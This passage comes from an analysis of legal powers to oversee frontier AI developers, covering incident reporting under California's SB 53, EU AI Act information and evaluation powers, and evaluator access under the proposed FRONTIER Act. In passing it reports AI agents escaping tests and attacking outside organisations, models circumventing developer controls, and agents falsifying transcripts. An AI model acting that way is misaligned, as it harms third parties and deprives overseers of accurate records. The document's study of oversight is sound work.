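In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the rogue AI incidents by ordering state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. The resulting recommendations, announced on November 18 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include expanded incident reporting. The governor cannot amend SB 53 himself, so the current definition stands until the legislature changes it. SB 53 requires an annual review only of its definitions of the models and developers it covers.

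LawAI would make certain events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed. These include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. LawAI would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models and to near misses that the developer considers important.

A duty to report observable events is much easier to enforce than one that depends on a judgment about catastrophic risk. But "circumvention of controls" could cover thousands of trivial episodes in training, and a small office might miss the important report among them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, therefore treats the sorting of incident information as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law, and says the state must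 ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. A sensible compromise would require developers to report attacks on outsiders and thefts of weights immediately, and to report minor circumventions that they contained as periodic totals.

### What reaches an outside evaluator

Evaluators can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, apart from any redactions. California's public-records law normally gives anyone a claim to see documents that a state agency holds, but SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but that list doesn't include evaluators or other developers whose systems may have the same flaw.

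New York also exempts incident reports. Its exemption for internal-use assessments appears to contain a drafting error, since it refers to section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. Someone could cite the error to try to obtain the summaries, though a court would probably correct the reference. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish what it receives. LawAI notes that the Act allows European regulators to share such information with their American counterparts.

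California's legislature justified the secrecy by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reason is convincing while a flaw can still be exploited, but less so a year later, when the developer has fixed the flaw and researchers want to know why it occurred.

The public will get an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Because there are so few frontier developers and the definition of an incident is so narrow, California's summary may contain only a handful of cases, or none. An evaluator might learn from it that two incidents involved internal use, but not which models to test. A low total would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong or that little of what went wrong met the definition.

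Assembly Bill 11636 (New York State Assembly, 2026), introduced in July, would give one kind of evaluator much more information. Each large developer would have to hire a verifier and give it everything the company had filed with the state, along with unredacted versions of its published documents. The bill went to committee and is not law.

Evaluators can also report incidents themselves. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so an evaluator who files one has no claim to have it reviewed. Filing may also breach a confidentiality agreement, since SB 53's whistleblower rules protect certain employees but not outside contractors.

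### Checking a report that the developer wrote

Incident reports are most useful to investigators, who need to know that something happened before they can find out why. They also help compliance auditors, who can compare what a company told the state with its framework and its logs. They help capability testers only by suggesting which abilities to test. The short statement California requires gives even investigators only a starting point, since it doesn't have to include transcripts. Signatories of the European Code promise more, including a root cause analysis, but the developer writes that analysis too.

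A company reporting its own failure has a motive to understate it. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter outright lies. But the prohibition doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith, and nobody can tell whether a misstatement was an honest mistake without seeing the evidence behind it.

A developer can also meet a 72-hour deadline with an honest but inaccurate report, for example if it relied on transcripts its agents had falsified, as some of OpenAI's agents did. In both California and New York, the developer may file an amended report when it learns more, but neither statute expressly requires it to.

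The evidence may be gone by then. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but not to preserve the logs or the model from an incident. LawAI recommends requiring companies to preserve that evidence for five years. It also finds nothing in SB 53 that lets Cal OES require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, so an official who doubts a developer's account must rely on some other law to demand more.

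## Powers to demand: what a regulator can require on request

Unlike Cal OES, the European Commission can demand the evidence behind a developer's account. Its powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026.

### How a request creates a duty

Suppose the Commission wants the logs of an AI agent that attacked an outside organisation. Before it asks, the developer may keep them to itself:

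Privilege(developer, Commission, withhold the logs)

The developer also has a liability, because the Commission can end this privilege. Once the Commission sends a valid request, the developer's position becomes:

Duty(developer, Commission, supply the logs by the deadline)

If the developer refuses, it breaches this new duty, and the Commission can use a second power to fine it, which creates a duty to pay. Refusing is itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the developer did anything wrong before the request.

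All this depends on the request being valid. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lists what a request for information must contain: its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can ask for more than the documents the Act already requires developers to keep only if it needs the information to assess compliance. A developer that considers a request invalid can ignore it and defend itself later, but if the court disagrees, the developer will have been in breach since the deadline.

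### From an alert to a fine

The other steps are in *Article 90*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | Who can act, and when | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 90, alerts | The scientific panel, if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | Nothing yet |
| 91, information | The Commission, to assess compliance | Supply documents and answers |
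| 92, evaluations | The AI Office, if the Article 91 answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Give access to the model |
| 93, measures | The Commission, where necessary and appropriate | Comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101, fines | The Commission, for intentional or negligent breaches | Pay up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

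The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the scientific panel. Under the panel's rules (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), at least a simple majority of members must agree to an alert. The AI Office may then use its other powers but doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but the Commission can decline. An outside evaluator has no formal role in this process, but she can take alarming results to a panel member, since an alert may include any information the panel considers relevant.

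After consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when a developer's written answers were not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the second route as requiring an alert from the panel. But the Act allows such investigations "in particular" after an alert, and therefore also without one. The second route doesn't require a suspected breach either, which is useful for alignment assessments because a model can be dangerous even if its developer followed every rule.

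Article 93 makes some remedies depend on access. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but no such condition applies to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, the article lets the Commission have a model recalled without testing it, but not order a smaller fix without testing. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was necessary without evidence from testing. A recall would also do little about a model that the developer has never released.

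A developer may instead offer commitments during what the Act calls a structured dialogue, an exchange with the AI Office that can precede a formal request. The Commission can make these commitments binding, so the developer can't simply withdraw them as it could a public pledge.

None of these articles expressly allows officials to search a developer's offices or compel its staff to give interviews, so an official checking whether engineers follow a written policy may have to rely on written answers. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but the paragraph that creates the power to penalize covers only fines. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission can charge a developer for each day it refuses access, although it could send a new request and fine the developer again.

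### What the implementing rules add

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to query a model, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. This could have been read as little more than an ordinary customer's access until the European Commission settled the question in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

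Under this regulation, the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. This covers most of what Charnock and colleagues put in their highest access level, if the evaluation's objectives call for it. The Commission must specify the components, conditions and deadline in a formal decision, and it may set minimum speeds. The developer must ensure that technical constraints don't materially impede the evaluation.

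The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of its access. A company that could watch the tests might learn what the evaluators suspect, or train later models on their questions. Evaluators still need a way to check that the company has supplied the right model, since switching off the logs doesn't prove this.

Developers have several safeguards:

- Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages.
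- The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file under confidentiality terms.
- The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a normal maximum of ten years.
- The Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. It can also increase one, so a developer that appeals takes some risk.

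The Commission can request information or evaluate a model before opening formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening them if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach of the Act.

### An expert who acts for the Commission

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. An appointed expert could then examine a model's weights even if the developer had previously refused her access. She would have a privilege to use the Commission's access for the evaluation, but no power to demand anything herself. The Commission makes the request, and Article 101 penalises a failure to give access "to the Commission". If the developer cuts her off, it breaches its duty to the Commission, and she can only report the problem.

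This arrangement is enough for a fixed set of tests but works less well for an incident investigation, in which one transcript often leads to a request for another. METR went back to OpenAI for more data several times during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An appointed expert would have to persuade the Commission to make each new demand, unless the Commission's first decision was broad enough to cover the material. The Commission could reduce the delay by ordering the developer, as a condition of access, to supply further items within a stated category whenever the expert asks. Her request would then trigger a duty, but the developer would still owe that duty to the Commission.

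The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, directly from the scientific panel, or through ordinary procurement. The developer may object that an expert lacks independence or expertise, but it can't veto the appointment. Appointed experts must protect confidential information, so they aren't free to publish whatever they learn.

Independence may be the hardest condition to meet. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations have the most relevant experience, largely because developers have agreed to give them access. The regulation doesn't disqualify them automatically, and it shouldn't, because a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. But an evaluator that accepts a developer's invitation may be less eligible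 to act for the Commission the following year.

### The first uses of these powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators and how they respond to outside safety recommendations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) adds that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

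In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a "simple request", but not for ignoring the request. The AI Act makes no such distinction. Article 91 obliges the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it for failing to do so. The better reading is therefore that the Commission's first letter already creates the duty, and its second letter is an optional warning.

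In October, the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

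According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet demanded access to either company's models.

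The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both sets of agents escaped from tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. OpenAI could also argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. A misleading answer to an October request would be a separate breach, and the retroactivity argument wouldn't apply to it.

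### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The detail comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily. Most of the relevant developers have signed, but Meta declined in July 2025.

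Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access these evaluators should receive, which can include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought, and the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

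One of two exceptions is that a company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that judgment rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. Comparing benchmarks is reasonable for a small update whose main danger comes from its abilities, but it is less convincing for alignment, because two models with the same scores may behave differently when they detect no signs of testing.

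The other exception applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator early enough and fails to appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But the company sets the terms of the job, so it could offer so little time or freedom that no qualified evaluator would accept.

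The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July. Its report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026), calls for evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Public scores would make it harder for a company to claim that it could find no suitable evaluator. But if the scoring were very strict, fewer evaluators would qualify and more companies could use the exception.

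The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model after its release. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing findings. Technical retaliation should include closing an account, which HackerOne's safe harbour doesn't cover. Evaluators lose the protection if, for example, they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. The promise is part of the programme for selected evaluators, so an independent researcher with an ordinary account can't count on it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, has asked for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions of the Code.

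An evaluator probably can't enforce any of this herself. The Code contains commitments that companies make to show the AI Office that they comply with the Act. Breaking a commitment does not automatically breach the Act, but the AI Office may treat it as evidence of a breach. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take such commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that build products on another developer's model can lodge a formal complaint, and if the Commission opens proceedings as a result, it must hear the complainant before closing them. Evaluators have no equivalent entitlement. They can use the AI Office's general complaint tool, but the Office is not obliged to take up their case.

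The easiest remedy is a contract that repeats the Code's promises, because it gives the evaluator a claim of her own. Without such a contract, her best hope is that the Commission asks developers about external evaluators' access. It did so in its August requests, so a company that had denied an evaluator access would have had to disclose this or risk giving a misleading answer.

The AI Office is now considering a more ambitious form of access, embedded evaluations, and in *Call for participants* (2026) it invited proposals on them for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include who should resolve disputes about widening an evaluation's scope and when a developer may redact or delay a report. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The Commission can already demand employee-level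 access for a particular evaluation, but it must state the purpose and show that the access is appropriate to that purpose. A permanent team without a defined task would be difficult to fit within that power.

### American investigative powers

American authorities can also demand information from AI developers. Their powers come mostly from older consumer protection laws and are better suited to obtaining documents and testimony than to testing a model.

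The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. When the FTC suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that covers documents, written answers and testimony. OpenAI received one in 2023.

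A company that ignores a civil investigative demand faces no immediate fine, because the FTC must first ask a federal court to enforce the demand. On Cullison's strict reading of Hohfeld, the demand therefore exposes the company to a duty that a court may impose, but creates no duty by itself. The European Commission can fine a company first and defend the fine in court afterwards, which gives the company more reason to answer promptly.

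State attorneys general have similar powers. The Texas attorney general sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 over chatbots that presented themselves as mental health tools. California's attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating possible violations of state law. This power partly fills the gap in SB 53, because the office that can sue over a false incident report can also demand the records behind it. But the attorney general needs a reason to investigate, and a short incident report may not provide one.

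Private litigants can sometimes get more direct access to a model than regulators can. In a federal lawsuit, one party may ask that it or its representative be allowed to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" relevant material that the other party controls. An outside expert could test a model through the litigant's power, much as an appointed expert in Europe relies on the Commission's. The developer can object that the request is irrelevant or too burdensome, and the judge decides. The litigant also needs a viable case against the developer, and a protective order will usually keep the results confidential.

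No federal agency has a general power to order a developer to submit a model for testing. President Biden came closest in October 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act to impose a duty on developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. His order gave officials no power to run their own tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit advanced models to a programme run by the Department of Energy, but it has not become law. The review framework and the accord that the Trump administration arranged in 2026 both depend on companies' consent. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, so the new Congress may return to the question.

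### Whether an unused power matters

A regulator's power to demand information puts little pressure on a developer if the regulator doesn't use it. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in August, while the Commission was still assessing written replies about it in December. METR got its answers without any power to demand them, though the Commission was asking partly different questions.

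A shortage of technical staff would make this worse. Officials have to know which logs to request and recognise when an answer is evasive. Outside experts can run the tests, but someone at the Commission must still decide what to demand and what to do with the results. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, organisations complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. Martino Lena adds that developers still partly decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, so the AI Office may receive complete records without seeing the choices behind them.

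Defenders of the powers can reply that the threat of using them changes what companies offer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman made the threat openly on September 11, when he reminded developers that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents before the October requests, which fits this argument, but companies have also volunteered material to METR, which can't threaten them with anything. OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation four days before the Commission's powers took effect, so it may have wanted to look cooperative to the Commission, or it may have wanted to reassure customers after a very public failure.

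The Code provides better evidence, because most leading developers signed it a year before the Commission could fine anyone. They thereby accepted detailed commitments on external evaluation that the Act doesn't spell out. Their incentive was that signing gives them a simpler way to show compliance once enforcement begins. This incentive doesn't work on every developer, since Meta refused to sign.

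The threat of fines is probably strong enough to make developers answer the Commission's letters, but it is weaker where a developer thinks the Commission couldn't tell a full answer from a selective one. Conducting an evaluation would change that in a way that larger fines wouldn't. The Commission could pick a developer that has already described its safeguards in writing, appoint experts to test the model under Article 92, and compare the results with the description. Other developers would then have to assume that the Commission might check their answers too.

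## Access rights written into law for private auditors

An expert whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model cannot herself demand anything from the developer. A legislature could change that by giving private evaluators entitlements of their own. British law has given company auditors such entitlements since 1900, and EU law has more recently given them to people who audit or study large online platforms.

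### Company auditors in the United Kingdom

Most UK companies above a modest size must have an outside accountant audit their annual accounts. Section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives the auditor "a right of access at all times" to the company's books, accounts and vouchers. She may also require officers, employees and certain others to provide the information and explanations she thinks necessary for the audit.

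Under section 499 of the UK Companies Act 2006, an auditor's entitlement to see the company's books is a claim, because the company owes her access from the moment she is appointed. Her entitlement to explanations is a power, because she creates the duty to explain by asking. For example, a finance director has no duty under the section to explain an unusual payment until the auditor asks him to.

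The auditor decides what information is necessary, so a company can't refuse to answer merely because it considers a question irrelevant. She can also question people who have left the company about their time there. But nobody has to disclose material protected by legal professional privilege, and prosecutors generally can't use an employee's answers against him.

Section 501 makes it an offence to fail to answer the auditor without delay, unless answering was not reasonably practicable. The maximum fine is only £1,000. Knowingly or recklessly giving her a materially misleading answer can bring two years in prison. The auditor also keeps any right she has to seek an injunction to enforce her entitlements, so she need not wait for a prosecutor. If she still can't get the information she needs, section 498 requires her to say so in her report.

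The auditor therefore has legal entitlements against a company that pays her. Separate rules limit how easily the company can dismiss her for using them.

### Platform auditors and researchers in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. As in British company law, the auditor has a claim to access and a power to require answers. But the Act leaves enforcement mainly to the European Commission, which can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

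Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access. To get non-public data, a researcher applies to a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. If the Coordinator approves her and sends the platform a reasoned request, the platform must give her the data. Her claim depends on the regulator's power, because her application alone creates no duty for the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then suggest another way to meet the request.

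Article 40(12) requires no approval from a regulator for data that is public on the platform, such as posts. Researchers who meet the conditions have a claim directly against the platform.

The Commission first enforced this claim on December 5, 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. For one of them, the Commission found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches concerned paid verification badges and X's advertising archive.

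The decision shows that a statutory claim can override terms of service, which AI companies also use to restrict research. It also shows that a regulator can be slow to enforce such a claim. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023, but its decision came too late to help a researcher who wanted data for a study of the 2024 European elections. X then challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. The case did not test access to non-public data, because the detailed rules for that had applied only since October 2025.

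Researchers have also tried to enforce Article 40(12) themselves. In February 2025, within weeks of suing, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International obtained an interim order from a Berlin court requiring X to provide data about the German election. The order did not last. The court dismissed the application in May for lack of urgency, though it accepted that German courts could hear such a case.

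| Provision | Holder | Type of entitlement | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies Act, s. 499: books | Company auditor | Claim | Auditor, by injunction |
| Companies Act, s. 499: explanations | Company auditor | Power to create a duty to answer | Auditor, by injunction; prosecutors |
| Digital Services Act, Art. 37 | Platform auditor | Claim to access; power to require answers | Mainly the Commission |
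| Digital Services Act, Art. 40(4) | Vetted researcher | Claim that depends on a regulator's power | Mainly regulators |
| Digital Services Act, Art. 40(12) | Qualifying researcher | Claim to public data | The Commission; possibly the researcher, in national courts |

### The FRONTIER Act

A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create similar entitlements for private bodies that assess AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

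The amount of outside scrutiny depends on a developer's size. Revenue and spending include those of its affiliates over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Required outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
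| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company that spends $20 billion on AI but earns only $3 billion would not need a licensed verifier, however dangerous its models were. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, more of their developers could fall outside the rules, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover them.

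A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out their methods. The developer would choose and hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The verifier's work would cover models the developer uses only internally, so a developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping its strongest model off the market.

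Section 5(e) requires the developer to give the verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the verifier's work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as access "at any time", but the bill's text is weaker. A developer that took a week to produce some logs might still have given timely access, depending on how urgently the verifier needed them.

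In Hohfeld's terms, the verifier has a power to create a duty by making a request, and then a claim to what it requested. The UK company auditor has similar entitlements, except that she may require explanations she thinks necessary, whereas the American verifier would be entitled only to what is "reasonably necessary". If the verifier and the developer disagreed about a request, a court would have to decide.

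"Systems" should include the models, since a verifier can hardly assess safeguards without testing the models. But the access clause does not mention weights, activations or training data, while the section on state law lists "model weights, training data, source code" among the things that states could no longer require developers to show to outside assessors. A developer could argue that Congress left these items out of the access clause on purpose, since it named them elsewhere. The clause is probably broad enough to defeat that argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by using the same list in both places.

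Under section 4(c), the developer must give the annual auditor similar access without waiting for a request, so this entitlement is simply a claim. However, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid her to copy them or take notes. Restrictions on the licensed verifier must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

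Some organisations that test AI models may not want to become licensed verifiers. The bill lets a verifier subcontract part of its work to a specialist, which would "stand in the place of" the verifier. The bill lists the obligations that pass to the subcontractor but doesn't clearly pass on the entitlement to access, so a specialist would be wise to have the verifier request access on its behalf.

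### What the verifier could do about danger

A verifier would have a duty to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk because its safeguards were inadequate. The Secretary would have the power to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary again found an imminent risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

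The 72 hours would start when the verifier reached its conclusion, which could be long after the first warning sign. A developer could therefore delay the referral by delaying access, so it is especially important that someone can enforce the access clause quickly.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. As the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore lead to an assessment by a verifier with access to the company's records, even if the company hadn't invited one.

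### Who could enforce the access clause

A developer that violated the access clause could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Withholding logs for 90 days could therefore cost up to $90 million. A company is "very large" if its revenue over three years exceeds $5 billion, so the penalty would be less than 1.8 per cent of that revenue, and much less for the biggest companies. A court could also issue an injunction ordering the developer to provide access, which would usually be more useful to a verifier than a fine.

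But the verifier could not ask for either remedy under the bill. Only the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who have opted in could bring a case. The verifier could "refer any violation" to them, but this referral is not a power in Hohfeld's sense, because the attorneys general could ignore it and it would not itself change anyone's legal position.

A court would also be unlikely to let the verifier sue. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that private parties can sue under a federal statute only if Congress intended to let them. When a statute assigns enforcement to public officials, courts often conclude that Congress meant to exclude private suits.

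On the interest theory, the verifier would still hold a claim, since the developer could comply only by giving the verifier access. On the will theory, the verifier would hold very little, because officials would decide whether to enforce the duty. On Cullison's strict reading of Hohfeld, the developer would owe its duty to the government, since only the government could sue for breach.

An attorney general can filter out requests that are excessive or would put sensitive information at risk, and has more resources for a long case than a small verifier does. However, the US Attorney General serves at the president's pleasure and may not want to confront a company that the administration favours. State attorneys general are therefore a useful alternative, but they would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If no regulations appeared, the Under Secretary or a developer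 could argue that no state had validly opted in. The US Attorney General could also pause a state's case by suing over the same violations.

The developer hires the verifier, so their contract could supply some of what the bill leaves out by repeating the access clause and letting the verifier sue for breach. The bill preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include contract law. But a developer would have little reason to offer such a term, and a verifier competing for the job might not insist on it. The Under Secretary could try to make the term a condition of every licence. It would be simpler for Congress to add a sentence like the one in section 501 of the Companies Act, allowing verifiers to seek an injunction themselves.

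Verifiers would have some leverage even without going to court. Their reports would have to describe any material limitation on access, much as a UK auditor's report must. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. This risk would give it a strong reason to press for evidence before approving anything.

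The bill gives verifiers an immunity too, but only against lawsuits over losses from the catastrophic risks of models they assessed. It does not cover death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity would make the work easier to insure, but it would not prevent a developer from refusing access. It would also remove one incentive for careful work, since victims could not sue a verifier for mere negligence.

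### Support, objections and current status

OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill and had never before backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This support is significant because OpenAI would probably have to hire a verifier itself. But OpenAI may not support the access clause as written, since a company can favour audits in principle and still want more control over what auditors see.

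The policy groups quoted in *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, were mostly enthusiastic about the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws. AVERI wanted clearer auditing provisions and asked that federal rules be ready before they displaced state laws. Trahan's office chose which statements to publish, so the collection probably makes support look broader than it was.

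The bill's text justifies AVERI's concern about timing. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one received a licence. The section that overrides state law has no delay, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. States could therefore lose their rules on outside assessment before any federal verifier was at work.

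The rules also depend on an Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, objects that a single line among the definitions creates this position. If the position stayed vacant, or its holder had too few staff, there might be no licensed verifiers to use the access clause.

Another objection is that the FRONTIER Act has no protections for whistleblowers, an omission that *Congress moves at tech pace* also criticises. An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, included them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Verifiers could interview staff under the access clause, but an employee who fears losing her job may say little. British law at least limits the use of an employee's answers against her in a criminal trial.

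The bill is not yet law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The wording of the access clause may therefore change. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

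### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic shared its own draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a modified FRONTIER Act, with some provisions tougher than the original's and others more lenient. He thought the draft restricted state law so much that it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized the draft mainly for language that seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments, and because it appeared to set an extremely high bar for the federal government to block a company's models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better but defended its overall record.

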